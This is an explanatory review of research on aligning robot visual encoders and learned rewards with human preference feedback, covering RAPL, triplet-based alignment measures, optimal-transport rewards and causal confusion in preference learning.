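# Limits and open problems in aligning robot visual representations with human feedback

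## What does it mean to align a robot's visual representation with a person?

A robot that works from camera images first condenses each image into a much shorter list of numbers, called a visual representation. This list may leave out things that matter to the person the robot works for. Alignment is the degree to which the robot's representations group and separate situations the way that person would. Since 2023, robot learning researchers have tried to improve alignment by showing people videos of robot behaviour and asking which they prefer.

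In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to pick up a bag of chips by imitating 100 demonstrations, which covered several ways of doing it. The arm learned to pick up the bag, but it often squeezed the middle, which can crush the chips. The user wanted it held by the edges, and approved of the arm's behaviour only about 40% of the time over 15 arrangements of the scene.

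A robot's policy is the rule it uses to turn images into actions. Improving the policy requires a number that scores behaviour, called the reward. The true reward reflects what the user wants (edges good, middle bad), but the robot has only an estimate of it, the learned reward. A neural network called the encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, the visual representation, and the learned reward takes this list as input instead of the pixels. In the simulated experiments of Tian and colleagues, the list has 32 entries per image.

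In symbols, write $o^t$ for the image at time $t$, $\phi$ for the encoder and $r$ for the reward. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \, r(\phi(o^t)),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later moments count for less. The input to $r$ is $\phi(o^t)$ and never the image itself. If the edge grip and the middle grip come out of the encoder as the same 32 numbers, every reward computed from those numbers gives the two grips the same score, and no later tuning of the reward can undo that.

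### Finishing the task is not enough

An encoder can carry a lot of information about getting a bag off the table and almost none about how the arm held it. The bag ends up in the air whether the arm grips its edge or its middle. If training only requires the network to distinguish "bag on the table" from "bag in the gripper", it doesn't push the network to encode the difference between the two grips.

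*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured both task completion and how well robots satisfied a user's preferences. In its simulated household tasks, the instruction included a preference in plain words, such as keeping away from a certain object or picking up a mug by its handle. The strongest of the six robot models tested, π0.5, completed 97.5% of the tasks with a preference about movement and all of those with a preference about how to carry out a skill. Yet its successful runs averaged only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 for satisfying the preference. A success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the user got what they wanted. These results don't show that the representation is at fault, since a policy might well encode the mug's handle and still fail to use that information.

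The argument that the representation itself is at fault starts with how engineers train encoders. They usually use a proxy task, an exercise that needs no judgement from the user. One exercise hides patches of an image and has the network fill them in. Another, temporal cycle-consistency, uses many videos of the same task and trains the network to give similar numbers to frames from the same stage, so that the representation tracks progress. The engineer who picks the exercise is betting that what it teaches will happen to include what the user cares about.

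In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot had to push an object to a goal without entering an off-limits zone. They trained a progress-based encoder on 500 demonstrations and scored each moment by how close the current image was to an image of the goal. Videos in which the robot advanced towards the goal through the off-limits zone got high scores. In the second task, a robot arm had to push objects together rather than one at a time. They built a reward on an encoder that had learned by filling in hidden patches of images. The reward's rank correlation with the true reward was −0.1, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Further training the encoder on images from the task's own environment raised the correlation only to 0.19, so unfamiliarity with the scene was not the main problem.

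Progress through a task is still a popular training signal. *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (2026), for instance, adapts robot encoders by pairing human and robot frames that show similar progress. The weakness of this signal also shows up on real robots. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three recent general-purpose reward models with human rankings of real robot videos. The models ordered 72–77% of video pairs as people did on picking and placing, but only 52–62% on tool use, where guessing gives 50%. In one video, the robot hit a bowl it was supposed to avoid while lifting a lid, but the predicted rewards kept rising. The paper attributes the errors to a shortage of failure videos in the training data rather than to the encoders, so it is better evidence that progress differs from preference than that representations are at fault.

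### What an aligned representation would have to do

Bobu, Peng and colleagues give the fullest general statement of the problem in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (2024, first circulated in 2023). After reviewing more than 100 papers on robot learning, they argue that many familiar failures are the same failure, in which a person teaches from their own representation of the task and the robot's learning algorithm interprets the teaching as if it came from the robot's representation. Suppose the user prefers one video because the chips didn't break. If the robot's representation doesn't capture the grip, the algorithm has to attribute the preference to something else that differed between the videos, perhaps the path of the arm, and so it learns the wrong reward even though the user's answer was good.

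They want four things from an aligned representation. First, it should capture everything relevant, so that the person's true objective can be expressed in terms of it. In their example of a failure, a cleaning robot rewarded for collecting dust dumps it out to collect it again. A representation that contains only the amount of dust collected can't express "don't put dust on the floor". Second, it should leave out what is irrelevant, because a network will otherwise rely on coincidences that don't hold in a new setting. Third, learning it should take little of the person's time. Fourth, people should be able to inspect and understand it.

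Most of this fits into one formula. Let $\phi_R$ be the robot's representation, $\phi_H$ the person's, and $o_R$ and $o_H$ what each of them observes of the same situation $s$. Then Bobu and colleagues define alignment as

$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \lVert F^{\top}\phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \rVert^2 \; - \; \lambda \dim(\Phi_R).$$

The sum adds up the errors of the best linear translation $F$ from the robot's numbers to the person's. The last term penalises irrelevant content by adding $\lambda$ for every number the robot's representation uses. The translation has to be linear because of the requirement about the person's time. If only a very complicated function could recover "grip quality" from the robot's numbers, fitting it would take a great many human labels. The formula has no separate term for interpretability. The argument is that a good translation provides most of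 it, since one can then show people situations labelled in their own terms.

The paper acknowledges that it offers no practical way to solve this. The formula needs $\phi_H(o_H)$, the person's internal description of a scene, which nobody can observe directly, although the person can answer questions.

### Asking for comparisons

A preference query shows a person two or more videos of behaviour and asks which is better. Most later work follows the version from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Raters in that study watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to answer. They could also mark a pair as equal or impossible to compare.

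Instead of comparing videos, a person could demonstrate the task. This fails when people can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it, for example because the robot's body is nothing like theirs. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which seems hard for a person to demonstrate. People could also give each video a numerical score, but a rater who gives one video a 7 has to remember what a 7 meant twenty videos ago. Comparisons don't require a consistent scale, and Christiano and colleagues found them easier for people in some domains and just as useful for learning.

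Answering comparisons takes less physical effort than guiding a robot by hand, but there is no good evidence yet that it takes less mental effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared workload questionnaires from 12 people who answered preference queries with those from 12 others who had guided a robot arm by hand in an earlier study. Physical demand was far lower for the queries (3.8 against 31.7). Overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but that difference could easily be chance in groups this small, and most of it disappears when physical demand is left out. Comparisons can also be slow to collect. In the work with the real arm, Tian and colleagues took about a day to collect 200 rankings for a single task.

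*Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) notes that pairwise comparison is still the usual form of feedback, but it also mentions a newer technique that needs only a good-or-bad label on each video.

Learning from comparisons requires some assumption about how answers relate to what the person wants. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the total rewards of two videos, added up over their frames. The model gives the probability that the person picks the first as

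$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

If the edge grip is worth 2 to the user and the middle squeeze 1, the user picks the edge grip with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73%. This probability depends only on the gap between the two values, so a gap of 3 gives 95% and no gap gives 50%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

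To learn a reward, an algorithm applies the formula in reverse, searching for the reward that makes the recorded answers most probable. If a user chose the edge grip 73 times out of 100, the algorithm would infer a gap of about 1. The model implies that people almost never err when the gap is large, but in practice they err more often. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the probability of a correct answer at 95% even when the question is obvious.

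### Alignment as agreement on triplets

Comparisons also make it possible to define alignment without knowing the person's internal numbers. The definition comes from cognitive science, and robotics has borrowed the form given by Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. Given three items A, B and C, a person can judge whether A is closer to B than to C, and the same question can be answered by computing distances in any representation that defines them. The two sets of answers can be compared even if the robot's representation uses 32 numbers and the form of the person's is unknown.

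Tian and colleagues carried this over from still images to robot videos in their 2023 paper. Let $\Xi$ be the set of all videos that could arise in a task, and $d$ a distance between two videos after the encoder has processed their frames. A representation $\phi$ then defines a set of triplets,

$$S_\phi = \{(A,B,C) : d(\phi(A),\phi(B)) < d(\phi(A),\phi(C)), \;\; A,B,C \in \Xi\},$$

which contains every case where B lies closer to A than C does. The person's representation defines such a set too, $S_{\phi_H}$. Aligning the robot means finding the encoder that minimises $\ell(S_{\phi_R}, S_{\phi_H})$, where $\ell$ is some measure of the difference between the two sets.

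In the chips example, the arm in video A comes in from the left and takes the bag by its edge. In video B it comes in from the right and takes the edge, and in video C it comes in from the left and squeezes the middle. The user groups A with B, but an encoder that mostly encodes the arm's position groups A with C. The triplet (A, B, C) is therefore in the person's set but not the robot's, and each such disagreement counts against alignment.

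With a finite collection of items one can simply count. For $n$ items there are $n(n-1)(n-2)/2$ distinct triplets, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths define alignment as the share on which the two sides agree. They also work out what disagreement costs. If one party tries to tell another where a new item belongs, using only triplet answers, and their representations disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of triplets, the minimum number of answers grows by a factor of

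$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

At 10% disagreement, the listener needs about 1.9 times as many answers as with full agreement, and at 25% about 5.3 times. At 50%, no number of answers is enough. Above 50%, the number needed falls again, because a listener who knows that most answers are reversed can flip them. Tests on 491 image-recognition models, using more than 425,000 human similarity judgements, supported this prediction. The most and the least human-like models learned new categories from a few examples better than those in between. So alignment with people helps a model learn from little data, though it isn't the only way to do so. The tests used still photographs and classification tasks, and it is an assumption that the results extend to robot behaviour.

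Nobody can observe the person's whole set, because there are infinitely many possible videos. Even 100 videos make 485,100 triplets, which would take the user 400 to 670 hours to answer at three to five seconds each. Many of those answers would follow from others, so a method can use far fewer, but it always works from a sample. RAPL, the method in the two papers by Tian and colleagues on representation alignment, trains the encoder on such a sample.

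Several different representations may fit the same sample of answers. RAPL adds to this uncertainty because it collects rankings of which video is better and treats them as judgements of which videos are alike. People also give wrong or inconsistent answers, and Bobu and colleagues point out that it is hard for a robot to tell a noisy user from a gap in its own representation. Somebody also has to choose which few hundred questions to ask. In the 2023 experiments, a simulated user (a program with access to the true reward) gave every answer, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to real users.

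## How does a robot learn what matters from ranked videos, and how well does it work in simulation?

A reward for a camera-based robot has to capture which parts of the image matter and how much each outcome is worth. Direct reward prediction trains one network to learn both from a person's rankings of videos. RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning) uses the rankings only to learn which parts of the image matter, by tuning the visual encoder until the distances between videos fit the rankings. It then uses a fixed formula to score the robot by how closely its video matches a video of behaviour the person likes, so the scoring step needs no further rankings.

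Tian and colleagues based RAPL on an idea from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. Researchers in this field often reward a robot for matching features of the demonstrator's behaviour, such as the distance kept from a table edge. This works only if the demonstrator cares about those features. With images, nobody knows in advance which features matter, so RAPL uses human feedback to find them.

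### From rankings to distances

A person ranks a triplet of videos from best to worst, and RAPL assumes that the second video is closer to the first than the third is. This is always true if "close" means close in value. For example, if the videos are worth 3, 2 and 0 to the user, the second is 1 away from the first and the third is 3 away. But it may not be true if "close" means that the behaviours look alike.

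Most of the simulated experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image network, as the encoder, already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Tian and colleagues replaced its last layer with a new one that outputs 32 numbers, and trained only that layer. Because the layer takes 512 numbers as input, they used the rankings to set only about 16,000 of the network's roughly 11 million weights. This helps explain how so little feedback can be enough. It also limits what the encoder can learn from the rankings, because the new layer can only weigh and combine what the earlier layers already extract.

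Next, the method needs a distance between whole videos. Comparing the first frame with the first, the second with the second and so on would penalise a robot for starting a little late. RAPL uses optimal transport instead, which looks for the cheapest way to pair the frames of one video with those of the other. Give each of the $T$ frames in a video an equal weight of $1/T$. A table $\mu$ records how much weight goes from frame $t$ of one video to frame $t'$ of the other, so each of its rows and columns must add up to $1/T$. With $c$ as the cost of pairing two frames, the distance is

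$$d(\phi(\mathbf{o}_i),\phi(\mathbf{o}_j)) = \min_{\mu} \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=1}^{T} c\big(\phi(o_i^t),\phi(o_j^{t'})\big)\,\mu_{t,t'}.$$

The papers suggest cosine distance for $c$, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers.

Suppose each video has two frames, the encoder turns each frame into a single number, and frames are compared by the absolute difference between their numbers. An expert video is encoded as (0, 1), a video the user likes as (0, 0.9), and one the user dislikes as (0.5, 0.5). For the liked video, the best pairing matches 0 with 0 and 1 with 0.9. Each pair has half the weight, so the distance from the expert video is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. For the disliked video, every pair differs by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5 however the frames are paired.

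Finding the exact best pairing is slow for long videos with many numbers per frame. RAPL therefore solves an easier problem. It subtracts $\epsilon$ times the entropy of $\mu$ from the cost, which favours pairings that spread the weight. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this version quickly. It fills the table with the values $e^{-c/\epsilon}$, rescales the rows to the right totals, then the columns, and repeats until both sets of totals are right. In the example, $\epsilon = 0.1$ changes almost nothing. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, about 14% of the weight goes to the wrong partner and the liked video's distance rises from 0.05 to 0.18, so too large a value blurs the differences that the encoder is supposed to learn.

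### Training the encoder

The distances go into the Bradley-Terry model, with nearness in the place of reward. For a ranked triplet with A first, B second and C third, the model gives the probability that B is closer to A than C is:

$$P = \frac{e^{-d(A,B)}}{e^{-d(A,B)} + e^{-d(A,C)}}.$$

If A is the expert video, B the liked one and C the disliked one, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-(0.5-0.05)})$, or 0.61. Training changes the encoder's last layer to raise these probabilities across all the triplets. If the disliked video moved to (2, 2) and the others didn't move, its distance from the expert would be 1.5 and the probability would be 0.81. With cosine distance, which never exceeds 2, the probability can't rise above 0.88.

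In the 2024 paper, the formula for the distance has a minus sign in front of the transport cost. This can't be right, because the likelihood already contains a minus sign. With both, the correct answer in the example would have a probability of only 0.39, and training would pull disliked videos towards the best one. The minus sign belongs in the formula for the reward.

### From distances to a reward

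Once training ends, the encoder stays fixed. The robot attempts the task, and a program finds the best pairing $\mu^*$ between the frames of that attempt and those of a preferred demonstration $\mathbf{o}_+$. Each frame of the robot's video then gets the reward

$$r(o_R^t) = -\sum_{t'=1}^{T} c\big(\phi(o_R^t),\phi(o_+^{t'})\big)\,\mu^*_{t,t'}.$$

A perfectly matched frame gets a reward of 0, and any other frame gets a negative reward. In the example, the liked video's frames get 0 and −0.05, and the disliked video's frames get −0.25 each. The rewards for a video add up to the negative of its transport distance. Matching one frame limits the matches available to the others, so each frame's reward depends on all the other frames, and the program can't calculate it until the attempt is over.

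There is usually more than one good way to do a task, and matching against a single demonstration would penalise the others. RAPL keeps ten demonstrations, computes the distance to each, and uses the closest one.

It matters that the encoder is trained on distances between videos, before any reward is computed. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) tested a simpler design. It defined the reward as the negative squared distance between the current frame and a goal image, and trained the encoder on pairwise preferences through that reward. This is effectively direct reward prediction, because the encoder can incorporate the goal into its output, which leaves the network free to produce any reward that isn't positive. The two methods performed almost identically in the paper's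 tests.

Optimal transport has its own weakness in that it ignores the order of the frames. In the example, a video that runs (1, 0) has a distance of 0 from the expert's (0, 1) and earns a perfect score. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) raises this objection to a group of methods that includes RAPL. It gives an example in which a robot that visits the right subgoals in reverse gets the same reward as one that does the task correctly. This may do little harm in a pushing task, since the objects start away from the goal and can reach it only if the robot pushes them. It would matter more for a robot that has to fill a jar before putting the lid on.

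### The toy tests

Tian and colleagues first tested the method in X-Magical, a flat simulated world in which a simple robot pushes objects into a goal area. In the avoiding task, the true reward was the negative of the object's distance from the goal, with 2 more subtracted whenever the object came too close to an off-limits zone. In the grouping task, which had two objects, the true reward was the negative of the sum of the farther object's distance from the goal and the distance between the objects, so pushing them one at a time scored badly.

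RAPL and direct reward prediction learned from the same 150 triplets, which a simulated user had ranked by the true reward. A third method, the progress-based encoder, learned from 500 demonstrations. The robot then learned each task by trial and error, using the same algorithm for every reward. The paper counts an attempt as a success only if the robot completes the task with a high true reward. Over five training runs, RAPL's policies succeeded about 80% of the time at avoiding and 60% at grouping, roughly the same as policies trained on the true reward.

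RAPL also reached 70% success on the avoiding task after 10 rounds of training, while the true reward took 100 rounds. Although RAPL's reward is only an estimate of the true reward, it contains information from ten expert demonstrations, whereas the true reward gives the robot no example to follow.

These results make only a modest case against direct prediction, which Tian and colleagues call a competitive baseline in this environment. The progress-based reward failed more clearly, giving high scores for going through the off-limits zone. RAPL did better on preferences without getting worse at ordinary progress. When the researchers removed the grouping preference, so that only reaching the goal counted, RAPL with 150 triplets ended with about the same success rate as the progress-based method with 500 demonstrations.

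### The robot arm tests

RAPL's lead over the alternatives grew in a more realistic simulator, where a Franka robot arm had to push two objects together across a table. RAPL reached about 70% success, again close to the success rate of the policy trained on the true reward. None of the alternatives got much above 10% with the same amount of training.

Apart from direct prediction, the alternatives all used RAPL's matching formula and differed only in the encoder, so they help show where RAPL's advantage came from. One encoder was trained to fill in hidden patches of images, and was tested with and without extra training on images of the task. Another was trained on task progress, and a third, R3M, on a large collection of first-person videos of human activity with text descriptions. The most informative comparison is with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet but not on preferences. RAPL starts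 from this network, but the network failed with the same reward formula when it wasn't tuned on preferences. Optimal transport and the demonstrations therefore cannot account for RAPL's success without the tuned encoder.

A second task, clutter, added things for the encoder to ignore. The table held two rectangular blocks and four cubes in various colours, some of them the same blue as the goal area. The user wanted the rectangular blocks pushed together to the goal and the cubes left in place, regardless of colour. The arm also had to learn to grasp one block and push the other with it, because the gripper alone couldn't push a block steadily. RAPL succeeded about 65% of the time, similar to the true reward, while the alternatives again rarely exceeded 10%.

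Tian and colleagues also measured how well each reward correlated with the true reward over 100 videos per task. The table gives the average rank correlations, including those for a different robot arm, the Kuka.

| Reward | Franka grouping | Franka clutter | Kuka grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct reward prediction | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Hidden-patch encoder | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
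| Hidden-patch encoder, further trained on the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet encoder | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| R3M encoder | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

RAPL has the highest correlation everywhere, but 0.59 is far from 1. Surprisingly, such a reward trained policies about as good as the true reward did. One likely reason is that this training set-up could not exceed about 70% success with any reward. If so, we can't tell from the success rates whether the true reward was better. The correlations also predict success poorly. Direct prediction had a correlation of 0.38 on Franka grouping, yet its policy almost always failed, even as its learned reward rose. The correlation is measured on a fixed set of videos, but a robot learning by trial and error searches for whatever scores highest, including behaviour that gets a higher reward than it should.

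### How much feedback it needed

Cutting the number of triplets on Franka grouping lowered success gradually:

| Triplets | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 150 | about 70% |
| 100 | about 65% |
| 50 | about 58% |
| 25 | about 45% |

Most of the gain came from the first 25 triplets. The next 25 added 13 points, and the last 50 added only 5.

The evidence that RAPL needs less feedback than direct prediction is weaker. Tian and colleagues doubled direct prediction's data to 300 triplets and found that it improved slightly. They report that RAPL still outperformed it "by 75%" with half the data. This must be a relative figure, because RAPL's own success rate was only about 70%. It could mean that direct prediction's success rate was 40% (if RAPL's was 75% higher) or about 18% (if direct prediction's was 75% lower). RAPL was well ahead in either case, but direct prediction was tested with only two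 amounts of data, so we can't tell how many triplets it would have needed to match RAPL.

### Changing the robot

People may have to judge videos of one robot and then use another. Tian and colleagues tested whether the learned reward transfers between robots by training the encoder on videos of the Franka arm and using the resulting reward to teach the Kuka arm, with no further feedback. RAPL's policies did about as well as those trained on the true reward, while the alternatives hardly ever succeeded. However, the learned reward's correlation with the true reward dropped from 0.59 to 0.47.

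In X-Magical, the encoder was trained on a robot shaped like a short stick, which has trouble keeping two objects together. When a longer stick learned from the same reward, success at grouping rose from about 60% to about 80%. This increase would be expected if the reward captured the objects' positions rather than the original robot's appearance, because a longer stick is better suited to the task. Both experiments kept the task and the scene the same, so they provide little evidence about whether an encoder would still work in a different kitchen.

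Mattson and colleagues tried a harder version of the problem in X-Magical, using videos that mixed several robot bodies and included many poor attempts. They trained an encoder on ranked triplets, as RAPL does, but replaced the matching reward with the distance to a goal image and assumed that examples of the goal were available. Methods that used human feedback often produced rewards that worked on a new body, but they fell short of methods that learned only from good demonstrations. This is the nearest thing to an outside test of RAPL's triplets, but it used a different reward, so it can't confirm or refute the main results.

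### What the experiments supplied for free

Each of these tests gave RAPL some help that a real user might have to provide. The ten expert demonstrations are the most awkward, since people are asked for comparisons partly because they can't always demonstrate what they want. The 2023 paper's appendix describes the demonstrations as preferred videos from the preference data, which suggests that a user could pick the best of the existing videos instead, provided some of them were good. The demonstrations also complicate the comparison with direct prediction, which had the same triplets but no demonstrations to match.

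The policies received the true state of the simulation instead of images. This state included the exact positions of the objects and of the arm's joints (18 numbers for Franka grouping and 34 for clutter). Tian and colleagues chose this so that differences between policies would come from the reward and not from how well each policy processed images. The experiments therefore test whether a visual reward can train a policy that is already given the objects' positions. A policy that has to find the objects in a camera image might do worse with the same reward.

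The simulated user also made the learning task easier. It ranked every triplet by a short formula of distances and positions, so the robot always had one consistent rule to learn. A real person may care about several things at once, or weigh them differently from one day to the next.

### Open problems, and what has happened since

The 2023 paper ends with a list of what remained to be done:

- test RAPL with real people and real robots;
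- choose queries strategically, for example through active learning;
- cope with noisy answers;
- combine preferences with other feedback, such as language;
- update the visual reward while the robot is learning, and not only beforehand;
- learn from several people at once.

Tian and colleagues began work on the first item in their 2024 paper, with trials on a real robot arm. Others have since made progress in several areas, mostly by building different methods rather than extending RAPL.

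*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan et al., 2026) asks raters to name, in their own words, the respects in which they are comparing two videos, such as speed or carefulness, and to pick a winner for each. In one task, a robot had to move toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula. If one video shows it using its fingers and another shows it using the spatula but dropping the toast, it isn't obvious which is better overall, but it's easy to say which is more hygienic. Across four tasks on a real robot, the method beat the next best by 38 percentage points on average. The simulated results were less one-sided. On rearranging objects, the method succeeded 84% of the time, against 79% for ordinary preferences with the same number of comparisons, a difference well within the margin of error.

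This work is also relevant to RAPL's main premise, that predicting a reward directly from images takes too much feedback. The freeform method predicts rewards directly, using a large network already trained on images and text. For the toast task it used 295 pairs of videos, which yielded 1,477 judgements because raters typically compared each pair in about five respects. Torne and colleagues also repeat the cycle of collecting robot attempts, asking for preferences and retraining, which partly addresses the item about updating the reward during learning. They didn't test RAPL, so it is unclear whether a better starting network and richer feedback remove the need to align the encoder first.

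Others have worked on the matching step. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, replaced optimal transport with a measure that respects order, because transport tends to fail on long tasks. The measure estimates how likely it is that the robot has passed through all the stages of a demonstration in sequence. Let $m_j(t) = e^{-\lambda \lVert o_t - \tilde{o}_j \rVert}$ express how well the robot's frame $t$ matches the demonstration's frame $j$ (after encoding), where $\lambda$ sets how strict the match is. The coverage of the first $j$ stages by time $t$ is then

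$$K_j(t) = \max\big(K_j(t-1),\; m_j(t)\,K_{j-1}(t)\big).$$

The robot gets credit for a stage only in proportion to its credit for the earlier ones. The score at time $t$ is the coverage of all stages but the last, multiplied by the match between frame $t$ and the last stage. With the earlier expert video (0, 1) and $\lambda = 3$, a robot video that runs (0, 1) finishes with a score of 1, and the reversed video (1, 0) finishes with 0.05. Optimal transport gives both videos the same score.

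They also match each short segment separately against several demonstrations, so a robot can follow one expert at first and another later, whereas RAPL picks one demonstration for the whole video. Their method needs no human comparisons, because it labels whichever segment made more progress as the better one. It outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on a set of long simulated tasks. The ordering rule fixes one weakness of the matching step, but the method still measures similarity with R3M without aligning it to human feedback, and in RAPL's grouping task the reward from unaligned R3M had almost no correlation with the true one.

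Another result suggests that tuning the encoder may sometimes be unnecessary. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) left a pretrained video network unchanged and used it to extend about ten human or simulated labels to thousands of unlabelled pairs. Their method, VOTP, uses optimal transport to match unlabelled clips to labelled ones. If one clip in a pair resembles a clip that was preferred and the other resembles the clip rejected in that comparison, VOTP labels the first as preferred. On four simulated manipulation tasks, the resulting policies averaged 67.6% success, compared with 31.0% using a reward learned from the ten labels alone and 71.0% using the true reward. Changes in lighting, texture and background made little difference on the two tasks where they were tested.

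VOTP's encoder processes whole clips, which may help, since networks trained on video generally gave better results than networks trained on single images. But the simulated tests used images only for labelling, and the rewards and policies used the simulator's low-dimensional state. The tasks, such as opening a door or a drawer, were also ones where only success matters. RAPL's experiments tested preferences about how the robot completes a task, and every unaligned encoder failed in them. VOTP's experiments didn't include RAPL, so finding out whether a modern video network already captures such preferences would require testing one alongside RAPL on a task like grouping.

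*Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* does without a learned reward and adjusts an image-based policy directly, using 60 demonstrations of how the user wants a garment folded and 60 of how they don't. On real trousers, sleeves and T-shirts, this worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred demonstrations. It takes much more work from the user than ranking videos, since somebody has to guide the robot through the folds. The method still relies on an encoder, because it gives the most weight to good and bad demonstrations whose images have similar encodings, which are the hardest to tell apart.

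## What do preference comparisons leave undetermined about a representation?

RAPL treats a ranking of which videos are better as a judgement of which are alike, but a very small example is enough to show that the two judgements can differ.

### Ranking is not judging similarity

Suppose each video has a single frame, and two numbers describe everything in it: $x$, the seconds the arm wastes on a detour, and $y$, how hard it squeezes the bag of chips. The user's reward is $-(x+3y)$, so a unit of squeezing costs as much as three seconds of delay. Take three videos:

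- A = (0, 0), with reward 0
- B = (2, 0), with reward −2
- C = (0, 1), with reward −3

The user ranks them A, B, C, and RAPL infers that B is closer to A than C is. In plain distance, however, B is 2 away from A and C is only 1 away. To fit the triplet, the encoder has to scale up squeezing relative to delay by more than a factor of two. The learned distance therefore depends on how this user currently trades off squeezing against delay.

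Other triplets constrain the encoder much more. For example, the videos (0, 1), (3.1, 0) and (0, 1.1) have rewards of −3, −3.1 and −3.3, so they are ranked in that order. The best and worst videos are almost identical, yet RAPL treats the middle one, which has a long detour and no squeezing, as closer to the best than the worst is. A similar triplet exists around any two videos with equal rewards, and the gaps between its rewards can be arbitrarily small. An encoder whose output changes smoothly with $x$ and $y$ can satisfy all of these triplets only if it gives equally good videos identical codes. The simplest such encoder outputs one number, $x+3y$, which is the reward with its sign flipped.

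With 150 triplet rankings and one trainable layer, RAPL won't fully reach that point, because many other encoders also fit so few rankings. But training still moves the encoder in that direction, and more rankings do so more strongly.

Now suppose the user is in a hurry and the reward becomes $-(3x+y)$. The videos (3, 0) and (0, 1), which used to be worth −3 each, are now worth −9 and −1. An encoder that outputs $x+3y$ gives both of them a 3, so any reward built on it must score them equally, and the user has to start ranking again. How much worse a real RAPL encoder would perform is unknown. When Tian and colleagues dropped the grouping preference from one of their tasks, they retrained RAPL for the simplified task and didn't test whether the old encoder would work for the new priorities.

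One fair reply is that nobody wanted neutral similarity. Tian and colleagues describe the rankings as reflecting a "preference-based notion of similarity", and a user who wants intact chips gains nothing from an encoder that registers how alike A and C are in other respects. This reply works as long as one person uses the encoder for one fixed preference. But accepting it means giving up reuse, which is a large part of the appeal of learning a representation separately from a reward. It also makes RAPL look more like direct reward prediction than its description suggests. If the ideal encoder is the reward, RAPL's advantage must come from comparing whole videos and matching them to demonstrations, not from learning something richer than the reward.

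Researchers have asked people directly which videos are alike, but Tian and colleagues point out that this work used low-dimensional states such as object positions.

### Rewards that fit for the wrong reason

Even an honest ranking of two videos does not show which difference between them led to the preference. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every query shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the user always prefers the video with the large one. A reward that only tracks redness fits every answer, but if the colours are swapped, it leads the robot to pick the small box. Researchers use the term causal confusion for a reward's reliance on a feature that merely accompanies the preferred behaviour.

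More answers of the same kind can't separate the effects of two features that always occur together. Let $s$ be a box's size and $q$ its redness, each 0 or 1, and let the reward be $w_s s + w_q q$. In the training videos $s$ always equals $q$, so the reward is $(w_s+w_q)s$ and only the sum of the weights matters. The weights $(w_s, w_q)$ = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−4, 5) therefore fit equally well. A large blue box scores $w_s$ and a small red one scores $w_q$, but the data don't determine which score is higher.

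Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, in *CIVIL*, give a general account of how demonstrations can leave a robot's learned weights undetermined. The training inputs form a matrix $X$, and $W^*$ denotes the correct weights. If some inputs always vary together, there are nonzero $V$ for which $XV=0$, so $W^*+V$ fits the training data exactly as well as $W^*$. The error appears only when those inputs stop varying together. In their example, a cup always stands next to a bowl, and the robot may learn to reach for the place beside the bowl.

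*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem in preference learning. It trained small networks on the low-dimensional state of three simulated tasks rather than on images. For each task, a program answered 52,326 comparisons using the true reward. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In the other two tasks, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on the person's arm.

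| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failing policies scored higher on the learned reward than the successful ones did (45 versus 3 in Reacher), so poor policy training can't explain these failures.

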